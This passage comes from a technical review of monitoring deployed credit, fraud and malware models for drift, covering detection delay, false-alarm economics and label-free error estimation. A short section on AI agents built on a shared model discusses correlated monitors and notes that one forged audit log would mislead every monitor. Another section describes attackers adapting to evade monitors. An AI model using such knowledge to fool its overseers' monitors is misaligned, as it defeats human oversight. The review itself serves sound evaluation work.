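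When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error since deployment, which can hide a recent failure. Suppose the lender's model has an 8% error rate for 300 days and then jumps to 20%. With the same number of loans each day, the average takes another 100 days to reach 11%, even without any allowance for chance. The firm can avoid this by starting a new test every day and raising an alarm when any of them does, but the guarantee is then weaker. If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

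All of this requires outcome labels, so alarms are delayed when labels arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model's predictions of error, which requires an extra assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. For example, suppose the machine-made labels give an error rate of 5% on 10,000 new cases. On a small sample that also has true labels, the machine-made labels give 6%, but the real rate is 9%. Adding that three-point difference to the 5% gives an estimate of 8%.

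Zhang and colleagues prove that their method keeps the same kind of false-alarm guarantee even if the machine-made labels are poor. In their tests on images, language models and telecommunications, it raised alarms earlier than the version that used only true labels. The method still needs some true labels from every period, so it suits card payments better than new loans.

### What a warning is worth

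The value of an alarm depends on what it saves. The following figures are invented. A model fails once every two years, and each failure costs $40,000 a day until someone stops it. A monitor gives a lead time of 45 days over the chargeback review that would otherwise have exposed the problem. Its average annual saving is

0.5 failures × 45 days × $40,000 = $900,000

If each false alarm costs $60,000 in investigation and disruption, the monitor breaks even at 15 false alarms a year, before running costs.

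This calculation assumes that staff act at once and that the fallback replacing the failing model causes no losses. The saving shrinks quickly if these assumptions don't hold.

| What happens after a correct alarm | Annual saving | False alarms a year at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Staff switch at once to a fallback that loses nothing | $900,000 | 15 |
| Staff take 20 days to switch | $500,000 | 8 |
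| Staff switch at once, but the fallback loses $16,000 a day | $540,000 | 9 |
| Staff take 20 days, and the fallback loses $16,000 a day | $300,000 | 5 |
| Nobody acts | $0 | 0 |

If the fallback loses $40,000 a day, the alarm also saves nothing. If it loses $50,000 a day, acting on correct alarms costs the firm an average of $225,000 a year. A firm therefore can't work out what a monitor is worth without knowing how well its fallback performs.

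Even in the best case, 15 false alarms a year would be hard to tolerate. There would be one real failure for every 30 false alarms, and staff who have investigated dozens of them may well ignore the real alarm. Ignoring it would move the firm to the bottom row of the table.

A firm can also use these costs to choose its threshold, rather than considering only run length or error probability. The statistics-software company SAS calls this economic design. If the bank in the earlier example had these costs, raising h from 30 to 40 would cut false alarms from about 3.1 to 1.1 a year and save about $120,000. The two extra days of delay would cost an average of $40,000 a year, so the change would clearly be worthwhile. Raising h again to 50 would save about $42,000 and cost another $40,000, so the bank would roughly break even.

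A firm with many models has a further reason to choose a high threshold, because the same few people might have to investigate every alarm. If it used h = 40 for each of 50 similar models, it would get about 54 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week, although the savings would also grow with the number of models.

### When many firms share a model or vendor

This section has so far treated each firm's failure as separate. Two modelling papers from 2026 examine what happens when many agents or firms depend on the same technology, though neither measures real failures.

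Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study groups of AI agents built on one underlying model. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They argue that a fault in the shared model hits all of the agents together, so adding more agents does not average the risk away. They find a similar limit for monitors that share a source of error. If each of N monitors has error variance σ², and the correlation between any two is r, the variance of their average reading is

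σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

With a correlation of 0.3, five monitors reduce the variance to 44% of a single monitor's and 100 monitors reduce it to 31%, but adding more can never bring it below 30%. Because D is inversely proportional to the variance, detection can become at most about 3.3 times as fast, whereas five independent monitors would make it five times as fast. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of monitors that all read the same audit log, so one forged log would mislead them all.

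This floor limits only how fast a failure can be detected. In their model, a failure is undetectable only if it leaves no trace in anything the monitors measure, and in that case adding more monitors of the same kind does not help.

The delay also depends on the time between checks. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds on average with a check every tenth of a second, but the same formula gives more than 17 minutes with a check every 30 seconds.

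The algebra behind the floor is sound, but the floor's practical importance depends on r, which the paper does not estimate from real monitors. The wider model also makes strong assumptions. It reduces an agent's risk to two or three numbers that follow a simple random process, and a failure changes only their average drift. It also assumes that no monitor can intercept an irreversible action, such as a completed wire transfer. The conclusion that only prevention works against such actions follows largely from this last assumption.

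Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates an attack on an AI vendor that serves many banks. The simulated network has 60 vendors, 220 banks, about 2,500 vendor-bank links, and 1,400 interbank lending exposures. A compromised vendor impairs the banks it serves and can infect other vendors that share a customer with it. Badly impaired banks then pass losses to the banks that lent to them. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software against financial crime.

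| Importance of the first vendor hit | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Medium | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 12 | 0 | $0 |

In an accompanying scenario, fraud models miss more fraud during the first three days, but no bank records a loss. By day 4, about 40% of the banks are substantially impaired. When Leytes doubled the time vendors took to fix the problem, the average loss from an attack on a highly important vendor rose from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion. An attack on ten randomly chosen minor vendors caused almost no loss, which suggests that concentration matters more than the number of vendors attacked.

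These amounts are not forecasts, and Leytes did not calibrate the network to any country or vendor. The simulation assumes that impairment grows with a bank's reliance on AI and on the affected vendor, that losses pass between banks in proportion to their exposures, and that the vendor controls how quickly a fix arrives. It also assumes that a compromised vendor has a 10% chance per step of infecting each vendor with which it shares a customer. The average vendor shares customers with about 41 others, so these assumptions almost guarantee that an infection spreads through most of the network. Real vendors with a common customer may have no technical connection.

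The simulation also treats an outage, a corrupted model and a data theft as the same kind of impairment, so it cannot show whether a silent failure at a shared vendor would cost more than a visible one. It includes no fallbacks at the banks, though fallbacks that did not depend on the same vendor could reduce the losses.

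## Experiments on lending and payment data

Researchers can test a monitor on records of past payments and loans by hiding the outcomes from it and comparing its alarms with what happened. The most ambitious monitors they have tested use a learned error predictor, a second model trained to predict when the monitored model is wrong.

### Predicting a fraud model's errors

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard built an error predictor called PRODEM, for "proactive detection of model degradation". It has five steps:

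1. Train a fraud model on two months of payments.
2. Run it on the third month. Once the outcome labels for that month have arrived, mark each decision as right or wrong.
3. Train a larger neural network on the same payments. For each payment, it outputs an imitation of the fraud model's score and the probability that the fraud model's decision is wrong.
4. Run both models on each new month. If the fraud model flags a payment and the probability of error is above a cut-off, count a false positive. If it passes such a payment, count a false negative.
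5. Raise an alarm if the estimated share of fraud value caught falls below 0.75 times its baseline. Also raise one if the number of false positives, or their ratio to the frauds caught, rises above 1.25 times its baseline.

For example, if the baseline is 1,000 false positives a month, an estimate above 1,250 would trigger an alarm. The error predictor can be more complex than the fraud model because it does not have to approve payments in real time.

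PRODEM was tested on two private datasets, each covering nine months at a large card issuer. One contains more than 3 million payments a month, and the other about 5 million accounts a month. The first three months served as training data and the other six as test data. Both fraud models got much worse between the first and last test months.

| Change over the test period | Payments, actual | Payments, estimated | Accounts, actual | Accounts, estimated |
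|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | +201% | +170% | +173% | +144% |
| Share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% | −32.4% | −51.3% |

PRODEM's estimates for false positives were somewhat low but showed the scale of the problem. Its estimates for fraud value were much less accurate. They understated the decline by about 20 percentage points on one dataset and overstated it by about as much on the other, so a bank could not have corrected them with a single adjustment.

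PRODEM raised its first alarm in test month 4 on both datasets, one to two months before the other label-free methods. The best of those, which tracks how uncertain the fraud model's own scores are, raised its first alarm in month 5, and the rest did so in month 5 or 6. The paper does not report when chargebacks would have exposed the decline.

PRODEM's predictions for individual payments were only moderately reliable. Of the decisions it marked as wrong, 66% were wrong, and it found 64% of all wrong decisions. At these rates, for every 1,000 wrong decisions, it would miss about 360 and mistakenly mark about 330 correct ones, giving a total of about 970. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, which may explain why the monthly counts were useful. They may stop cancelling if fraud changes in a new way.

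The experiment's main weakness is that each dataset contains only one decline, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alarm every fourth month, whatever the data showed, would have matched PRODEM's result. The comparison with other methods is also hard to judge. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether a feature's distribution has changed. With millions of payments a month, it should detect tiny changes, yet its first alarm came in month 6. The paper does not explain how the researchers combined the results for 20 features into one alarm.

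Another problem is that the formula printed for the share of fraud value caught divides by the total value of fraud according to the true labels, which a bank would not yet have. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their estimates of that share were not label-free. The estimates for false positives do not have this problem.

The training schedule may be unrealistic too. The error predictor needs the labels for month 3, but if some take six months, the last arrive in month 9, after the alarm in calendar month 7. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, describe the same flaw in tests of credit models, which often train on outcomes the lender would not yet have known. A bank could avoid it by training the predictor on older payments, but those would reflect recent fraud less well. Solozobov adds that PRODEM's monthly estimates are too coarse for decisions a bank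 must make daily or weekly, and that outsiders cannot repeat the test because its data are private.

### An error predictor with few false alarms

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research designed their error predictor to keep false alarms rare. It has to separate large errors from small ones most of the time, but it does not have to estimate the size of each error accurately.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 old loans with known outcomes, and the predictor marks 1,000 of them as high-error. The lender checks these and finds that 800 marks are right (8% of all the old loans) and 200 are wrong (2%). To choose cut-offs, the researchers try many combinations, discard those where more than 20% of the marks are wrong, and keep the one that finds the most high-error cases.

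Suppose the predictor marks 16% of new loans as having high errors. The method subtracts 2 percentage points for wrong marks, which leaves at least 14% of new loans with high errors, compared with 8% of old loans that were correctly marked. It raises an alarm if the gap is larger than chance and the chosen tolerance can explain. The lender can check after every case because the method uses a confidence sequence.

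The subtraction assumes that the predictor will wrongly mark no more than 2% of new loans as likely errors. The lender cannot check this without labels. If it expands into lending to self-employed people, the predictor might mark many of their loans even though the credit model scores them accurately, which would cause a false alarm. In the researchers' experiments, the assumption held about half the time. When it failed, wrong marks often exceeded the limit by less than one percentage point. Even when the assumption holds, it only limits false alarms and does not guarantee that the method will detect a failure.

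The first large test used four public datasets, on home-equity credit, house prices, bicycle rental and health. The researchers removed certain kinds of case from the training data, such as most cases with a high value for one feature, and gradually brought them back after deployment. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts (its power), and 11% of its alarms were false (its false discovery proportion). A simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful only if the same test would have raised an alarm with true labels, so these figures exclude failures that the test would have missed even with labels.

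The second test used natural differences in US census data. The researchers trained models on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the shift. Any increase in a model's error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably small.

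Missing half of harmful shifts would be a serious limitation for a bank. The hypothetical monitor that saved $900,000 a year caught every failure. If it caught 48%, it would save $432,000 and break even at about seven false alarms a year instead of 15. The absence of an alarm would also be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 25 of a bank's 100 models have deteriorated. The monitor would raise an alarm for about 12 of them, leaving 13 deteriorated models among the 88 without an alarm. A model without an alarm would therefore still have about a 15% chance of having deteriorated, compared with 25% before the check.

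A monitor that catches more failures can also raise more false alarms. The researchers compared the error predictor with Detectron, which, like D3M, relies on disagreement between models. On batches of about 8,600 cases from the health dataset, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. When nothing had changed, Detectron raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 cases. Detectron might suit a bank that can easily investigate alarms, but a small team would struggle with that many.

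### Estimating performance after a change in customers

PAPE, the reweighting method of Białek and colleagues, estimates a model's performance without predicting individual errors. The earlier example of teachers, with a 5% risk of default, and seasonal workers, with a 15% risk, shows how the correction works.

When seasonal workers grow from half to three quarters of the people with the same score, each old teacher should ideally get a weight of 0.5 and each old seasonal worker a weight of 1.5. The recalibrated score is then:

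0.5 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1.5 × 15% = 12.5%

This is the correct default rate for the new mix.

The researchers tested PAPE on five prediction tasks, including income and employment, using census data from 50 US states. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on data from 2016, and tested them on data from 2017 and 2018. Removing small datasets and models that did worse than chance left 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches of 2,000 cases. The table gives each estimate's average error in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation in a batch's measured performance.

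| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Importance weighting | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Averaging confidence without reweighting | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 3.02 |
| Assuming no change | 1.68 | 2.54 |

Assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.8 if the models' performance had been stable. PAPE did much better than assuming no change, but only slightly better than importance weighting or simple averaging. On the F1 score, the confidence-threshold method from Garg and colleagues did worse than assuming no change.

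These results are useful evidence about covariate shift, but they aren't direct evidence about banking because the test contained no credit or fraud data. Most of the researchers worked for the monitoring company NannyML. They measured the accuracy of the estimates without setting an alarm, so the test gives no detection delay or false-alarm rate.

### Replacing models on a schedule

A lender can also replace its models regularly without waiting for an alarm. In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) compared this policy with leaving a loan-default model unchanged. In each new period, they trained several challenger models, using either all the available data or only a recent window. They tested these and the current model on the latest loans with known outcomes, then used the best one for the next period.

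The experiments measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

| Type of loan | Unchanged model, first period | Unchanged model, twelfth period | Regular replacement, twelfth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US peer-to-peer loans, monthly | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
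| US small-business loans, quarterly | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheeler loans, monthly | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

The peer-to-peer model's performance declined only a little in a year. The two-wheeler model lost more than a third of its advantage over random guessing, and regularly replacing it recovered only half of that loss. Replacement helped most with the business loans. By the twelfth quarter, the 30% of loans that the unchanged model ranked riskiest included 87% of defaulters, compared with 97% for the replacement model.

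Replacing a model still depends on labels that arrive late. For the peer-to-peer loans, a default meant falling 90 days behind within a year, so a new model could be trained only on loans at least about a year old. The new model also cannot correct for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, because the data cover only approved loans.

AUC can also miss failures. If a recession doubled every borrower's risk, the ranking of borrowers and the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would lose money on loans it had priced too low.

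Replacing a model on a fixed schedule requires no alarm, so it is a natural baseline for any monitor. None of the tests of PRODEM, PAPE or the J.P. Morgan method included this baseline. If a bank already replaces its fraud model every month, an alarm that leads to replacement prevents only the losses between the alarm and the next scheduled update.

### Negative results from 2026

Recent public tests show how monitors can fail even when they respond to the data as designed. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple credit model on LendingClub loans from 2008 and monitored it on 1.37 million loans up to 2018. The monitor combined four label-free checks, including the population stability index. It gave a "critical" warning every year from 2011 to 2018, even though the data contained no artificial fault.

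Those warnings may have been justified, because the borrowers had changed and the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018. But the evaluation did not measure the credit model's error rate, so it cannot show which warnings were right. By 2012 all four checks had triggered, so adding an artificial fault could not raise the combined warning further. As in Solozobov's test on card transactions, none of the checks responded to artificial concept drift.

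Comparing each year with a more recent period would reduce permanent warnings, but small batches can cause false alarms even when nothing changes. In a simulation of 30 days without drift, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the stability index raised an alarm nearly every day when batches had fewer than 200 cases. Correcting other detectors for repeated testing reduced their false alarms but made them miss more real changes.

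Models that update themselves create a different problem. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) tested a cumulative-sum monitor on a classifier that learns from every new label. After a sudden change, the classifier makes more errors and the monitor starts adding them up. If the classifier adapts quickly, its error rate returns to normal before the sum reaches the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm.

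As a result, the monitor could miss large failures more often than moderate ones. At one threshold, it missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. A lower threshold caught most of the larger changes but caused too many false alarms once the classifier made some errors under normal conditions. In public data on bank-account fraud, the drift was too weak for the monitor to detect reliably.

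A missed alarm matters less if the model has already recovered, but staff may never learn that fraudsters tried a new attack. The classifier in this test is a forest of decision trees that replaces outdated trees, and a firm could monitor those replacements too. However, the forest also replaces a tree about every 170 cases when nothing has changed, so a replacement does not reliably indicate a change. The experiment assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. A fraud model that waits months for chargebacks could not recover that fast.

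### The shortage of real failures

Most of these experiments use faults that researchers created, or treat differences between places and years as stand-ins for failures. The PRODEM and PDx tests are closer to real use, but together they cover only five datasets. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that researchers usually don't know when drift began in real data, and that artificial drift is often unrealistic. Without a known starting date, they cannot measure detection delay.

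More public data can solve this only if it includes dates. Liashkov and colleagues, at the firm zypl.ai, assembled 19 public credit-default datasets covering 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts. Their benchmark simulates late labels, but its stream of applications isn't tied to calendar dates, so it cannot test how a model's performance changes over time. Amed and colleagues also criticize popular credit datasets that omit the date of each loan.

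Concept drift is especially hard to study. PRODEM's fraud data probably contained some, since fraudsters change their methods, but the paper does not separate the effects of concept drift from those of covariate shift. Other tests mostly changed the mix of cases, the kind of change that label-free methods handle best. Leest and colleagues observe that research on label-free estimates has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

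PRODEM estimated the share of fraud value caught, but none of these experiments measured how much money a bank would have saved by acting on the alarm. A payment network could measure this by replaying several years of past payments, including long periods when the fraud model worked well. It would record every alarm, the date when chargebacks first exposed each failure, and the fraud losses in between. It would then subtract the losses that its fallback would have caused on the same payments.

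## Experiments on malware and intrusion detectors

Malware researchers have large public collections of dated samples, which credit researchers mostly lack. They can train a detector on old files, run it on newer ones and measure how its errors grow.

### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* contains about 370,000 malicious and 638,000 harmless Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. The researchers described each app by features readable without running it, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing. Then they ran the detectors, without updating them, on later apps.

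The table gives the results for LightGBM, a detector that combines many decision trees. The last two columns apply its error rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 malicious and 55,000 harmless apps. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a ratio of about 1 to 55 as close to what companies find on their own computers.

| Test period | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Alerts in the batch | Malicious apps passed |
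|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | about 2,500 | 17 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | about 1,500 | 505 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | about 1,100 | 641 |

By the last period, the detector misses most of the malware but raises fewer than half as many alerts. With fewer alerts and fewer blocked programs for users to complain about, a security manager could easily conclude that there were fewer attacks. Even analysts who checked every alert might not notice the failure, because the share of correct alerts falls only from about 40% to 33%. The researchers think the false-positive rate stayed low because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones.

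Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. The false-negative rate had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points in the middle period and 23 points in the last. A firm therefore could not have used its detector's age to estimate how poorly it was performing.

These figures do not describe commercial products, since no competent vendor would leave a detector unchanged for eleven years. The researchers also aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, whereas real malware is much rarer. They found far too few malicious apps from recent years to meet that aim, with only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. The averages weight each year equally, so 2025 counts as much as 2020, which has more than 46,000 malicious apps.

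The decline can be much milder. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar detector on Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. Without updates, its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. It missed an average of 6.4% of malware over the test months, compared with 4.2% for a version updated monthly.

### Withholding doubtful decisions

Conformal evaluation is the best-known method for monitoring malware detectors without waiting for labels. It compares each new file with past files of the class that the detector predicts, and withholds the decision if the new file looks too unusual. It works as follows:

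1. Choose a score for how unusual a file is within a class. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the detector gives to that class.
2. Calculate this score for past files whose true class is known.
3. When a new file arrives, let the detector predict its class, and calculate the new file's score for that class.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is (1 + the number of past files in the class with a score at least as high) / (the number of past files in the class + 1).
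5. If the p-value is below a chosen cut-off, withhold the decision and send the file to an analyst.

Suppose a detector gives a new file a 70% chance of being harmless, so the file's score is 0.30. Of 999 past harmless files, only 19 scored 0.30 or higher, because the detector nearly always gives harmless files a higher chance than 70%. The p-value is (1 + 19) / 1,000, or 2%, so the decision would be withheld at a 5% cut-off.

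If new files resemble the old ones, a 5% cut-off withholds about 5% of decisions. A much higher share suggests that the new files differ from the old ones, so the same calculation can also warn of problems with the detector as a whole.

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for malware as a way to identify ageing detectors while they are in use. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) introduced an improved version, Transcendent, which quarantines likely errors until an expert can examine them. It gave the method a firmer theoretical basis and matched or exceeded the original's performance with much less computation. The researchers also released the first public code for the method. The simplest of Transcendent's several versions sets aside one group of past files for comparison. Another version, which needs more computation, repeats the process with several groups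 and combines the results.

With this choice of score, conformal evaluation can catch an error only if the detector is unsure. If a malicious file looks so ordinary that the detector gives it a 99% chance of being harmless, its p-value will be high and the detector will pass it. Some of the malware that *LAMDA*'s detectors missed may have been like this, in which case conformal evaluation would have missed it too.

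### Conformal evaluation of network traffic

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to intrusion detection, where a model labels each network connection as harmless or as part of an attack. The system processes connections in groups and looks for low p-values. When it finds signs of change, it uses recent traffic to retrain the model and update the comparison scores. It makes the groups smaller when changes are frequent and larger when traffic is stable.

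The researchers recorded eight hours of traffic from each of ten consumer devices while launching attacks at set times. They then made more recordings for testing, which included a new kind of attack. They trained models on the first recordings and on two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2018. The table gives F1 scores, with the number of updates in brackets.

| Training traffic | One comparison group | Several comparison groups | FIRCE's cheaper version |
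|---|---|---|---|
| Own laboratory | 1.000 (0) | 1.000 (2) | 1.000 (2) |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.993 (0) | 0.986 (7) | 0.989 (4) |
| CICIDS2018 | 0.929 (2) | 0.981 (2) | 0.982 (2) |

The faster version performed about as well as the one with several comparison groups, and took 14% less time on the laboratory data and 60% to 64% less on the other datasets. Adjusting the group size saved far more time. On UNSW-NB15, checking after each connection led to 3,133 updates and took 57 hours. With adjustable groups, the system made seven updates in half an hour and had a slightly higher F1 score.

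These savings are useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that the alarms help. On two of the three datasets, the version that never updated its model did about as well as the versions that updated theirs. Even a fourth version, which made four updates on each dataset, had an F1 score at most about 0.002 higher than the never-updated version on those two. The change in traffic apparently did little damage there, so a monitor had little to prevent. Most of the attacks were also floods, which overwhelm a device with traffic and are hard to overlook. The espionage intrusions in Mandiant's figures, which went unnoticed for months, are much harder to detect.

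Barrett and colleagues do not report how many connections the system withheld, how often it raised false alarms, or how long it took to detect a change. If the system withheld many difficult connections and the scores cover only the rest, the scores would be misleadingly high.

The published algorithm for the version that needs less computation also has a flaw. It trains a model on all the past traffic and then uses the same traffic to decide which scores are normal. Models usually assign higher confidence to examples they have trained on, so ordinary new traffic could look more unusual than it is. The algorithm's division of the traffic into several groups doesn't prevent this, because the model has already trained on every group.

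### Retraining when a drift detector fires

Each update to a malware detector takes computing time and newly labelled files. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a drift detector, which monitors incoming files for changes, could reduce the number of updates. The paper uses "concept drift" loosely to mean any change in the data over time.

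The researchers used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families (groups of related malware). For each test, they put one family's apps in date order and divided them into batches of 50. The model's task was to distinguish these apps from those of a second family. The researchers compared never retraining the model, retraining it on every batch, and retraining it only when a drift detector raised an alarm.

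Their best drift detector draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch and counts how many fall outside it. If the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it changes enough in a later batch, the detector raises an alarm. The researchers then retrain the malware model and redraw the boundary. They also tried a detector based on clustering and a statistical test that compares consecutive batches. The table shows the results for a neural network, averaged over 20 pairs of families.

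| When the model is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When the boundary method raises an alarm | 94.9% | About 65% |
| When the clustering method raises an alarm | 94.8% | About 58% |
| When the statistical test raises an alarm | 93.8% | About 69% |

The boundary method lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and avoided about two thirds of the retraining. However, a firm could avoid as much retraining without a drift detector by retraining on every third batch. The study does not test this policy, so it cannot show whether the alarms triggered retraining at better times than a fixed schedule would.

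The accuracy figures measure how well the models told one malware family from another, not how well they told malware from harmless apps. The same 50 apps represented the second family throughout, so half of each test never changed. If the model that was never retrained got all of that half right, its accuracy on the changing family was only about 65%.

The researchers also chose each model's settings by its performance on the test apps, because they had too few apps for a separate tuning set. They describe the resulting figures as an upper bound and argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned all the models in the same way. But they chose the drift detectors' settings after seeing the results, whereas a firm would have to choose them beforehand.

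The most important assumption is that labels arrive immediately. Each new model trained on 30 labelled apps from a batch and classified another 20 from the same batch. Real malware labels can take weeks or years to arrive, so an early alarm might only show that a firm needs labels it does not yet have.

### Whether the signals come before the errors

A monitor's signal is most useful if it changes before accuracy falls. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested for this in six families of Windows malware. They trained a small decision tree on each two-month period and measured how much feature importance changed from one tree to the next. They then calculated how closely this signal correlated with the change in accuracy in the following period.

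For trees that distinguished between two malware families, the signals had an average correlation of 0.42 with later accuracy changes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two versions of Transcendent, with the share of decisions withheld as the signal, scored 0.23 and −0.08. The signals were weaker and inconsistent when the trees had to distinguish malware from harmless files, as a real detector does. One signal had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so a firm would not know whether a rise meant accuracy would improve or decline. Shortening the periods to two weeks weakened the correlations further.

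Each of these correlations is based on only a handful of periods. The comparison with Transcendent is also hard to interpret. The best tree signal measures similarity, so it is high when little has changed, whereas a high share of withheld decisions suggests that much has changed. If both signals worked, they should correlate with later accuracy in opposite directions. Kalný and colleagues report positive average correlations for both the tree signal and the better version of Transcendent, and do not mention reversing either signal.

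Other signals change too much to be useful as alarms. *LAMDA* listed the 100 features that mattered most to a detector each month. Consecutive lists typically had fewer than 20 features in common, so an alarm based on this overlap would almost always be on.

Methods can also look better on older data. *LAMDA* tested CADE, which identifies files that lie far from every known class and uses them to update a detector. On an Android collection that ends in 2018, the updated detector missed 12% of malware and flagged 1% of harmless apps. On the *LAMDA* collection, it missed 47% and flagged 17%.

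None of these studies measures detection delay in a way that lets a firm compare monitors. Alharbi and Syed have published a plan to do this, but no results yet. They would fix every setting in advance and define the start of a failure as the first week in which performance falls by a set amount. They would then count the weeks until each monitor raises an alarm, and compare that delay with the delay of a monitor that uses true labels and has the same false-alarm rate.

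### An opponent who adapts

Attackers study malware detectors and change their files until the files get through, whereas most borrowers do not study a lender's credit model. Fraudsters behave much like attackers, but a bank can at least expect cardholders to report many of the fraudulent payments its model missed.

Attackers can adapt to the monitor too. If a firm withholds decisions about unusual files, attackers have a reason to make malicious files look ordinary. They could also send many strange but harmless files to keep analysts busy. The expected 5% rate of withheld decisions depends on new files resembling old ones, and attackers can choose files that don't.

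Experiments on historical malware collections cannot test whether monitors resist attacks designed to evade them. The malware in these collections was written to evade the detectors of its time, not the monitors that researchers later tested on it. Barrett and colleagues list resistance to such attacks as an open problem, and Alharbi and Syed leave it out of their planned evaluation.

One response is to use evidence that is hard for attackers to change. Saul and colleagues combine an ordinary detector with rules about what a program does when it runs, since malware usually has to do certain things to achieve its purpose. A language model wrote the rules from older malware, and it also examines records of each new program's behaviour. The combined system still had an F1 score of 0.975 after a year without retraining. But the language model is several years newer than the test programs, so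 it may have learned about some of them from later security reports. It could perform worse on malware that nobody has seen before.

### Labels from other detectors

Malware labels often come from other malware detectors, whereas a chargeback comes from a cardholder, who has no connection with the bank's fraud model. *LAMDA* relies on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' scanners. *LAMDA* counts an app as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excludes apps flagged by one to three.

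If every scanner misses a new kind of malware, it will be labeled "harmless", and a detector that passes it will appear to be right. The true false-negative rate could therefore be even higher than *LAMDA*'s figures suggest. A firm that monitors its detector with such labels can discover that the detector has fallen behind its competitors, but not that all of them, including its own, are missing the same attack.

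The labels also depend on the chosen threshold and can change later. Requiring ten scanners to agree instead of four would remove 58% of *LAMDA*'s malicious apps. When the researchers rechecked the malicious apps from 2017, about 5% were no longer flagged by any scanner. To test whether unreliable labels explained the detectors' decline, they repeated the experiment with apps flagged by exactly four scanners, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. Performance fell sharply every time, so the choice of threshold is not the main explanation.

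### The cost of a withheld decision

When a detector withholds a decision, it falls back on an analyst for that one file, but the work adds up at scale. If a company checks 56,000 files a week and withholds 5% of its decisions, analysts have 2,800 files to examine. At an assumed ten minutes each, this takes about 470 hours, or a working week for about 12 people. Withholding only 1% would reduce the work to about 93 hours, but would let through more of the detector's errors.

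The number of withheld files also rises when the detector is failing, so the analysts have the most work when they are most needed. If they cannot keep up, the company must either leave files in quarantine, which may stop people from using legitimate programs, or release them unchecked.

An analyst can often determine within hours or days whether a withheld file is malicious, and the company can use these labels to retrain its detector on the kinds of file it found difficult. Lenders rarely have this benefit. The company still needs a random sample of the other files, because malware that looks ordinary will never appear among the withheld ones.

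## Experiments on language-model assistants and agents in finance and security work

Suppose a company's filing gives revenue of $400 million last year and $500 million this year, and an analyst asks an assistant for the growth rate. The assistant divides the increase by the new figure instead of the old one and answers 20%, when the right answer is 25%. The answer reads well, both revenue figures in it are correct, and no default or chargeback will reveal the mistake. A monitor for language models has to find errors like this in text or in a chain of actions.

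### Checking an answer against its source

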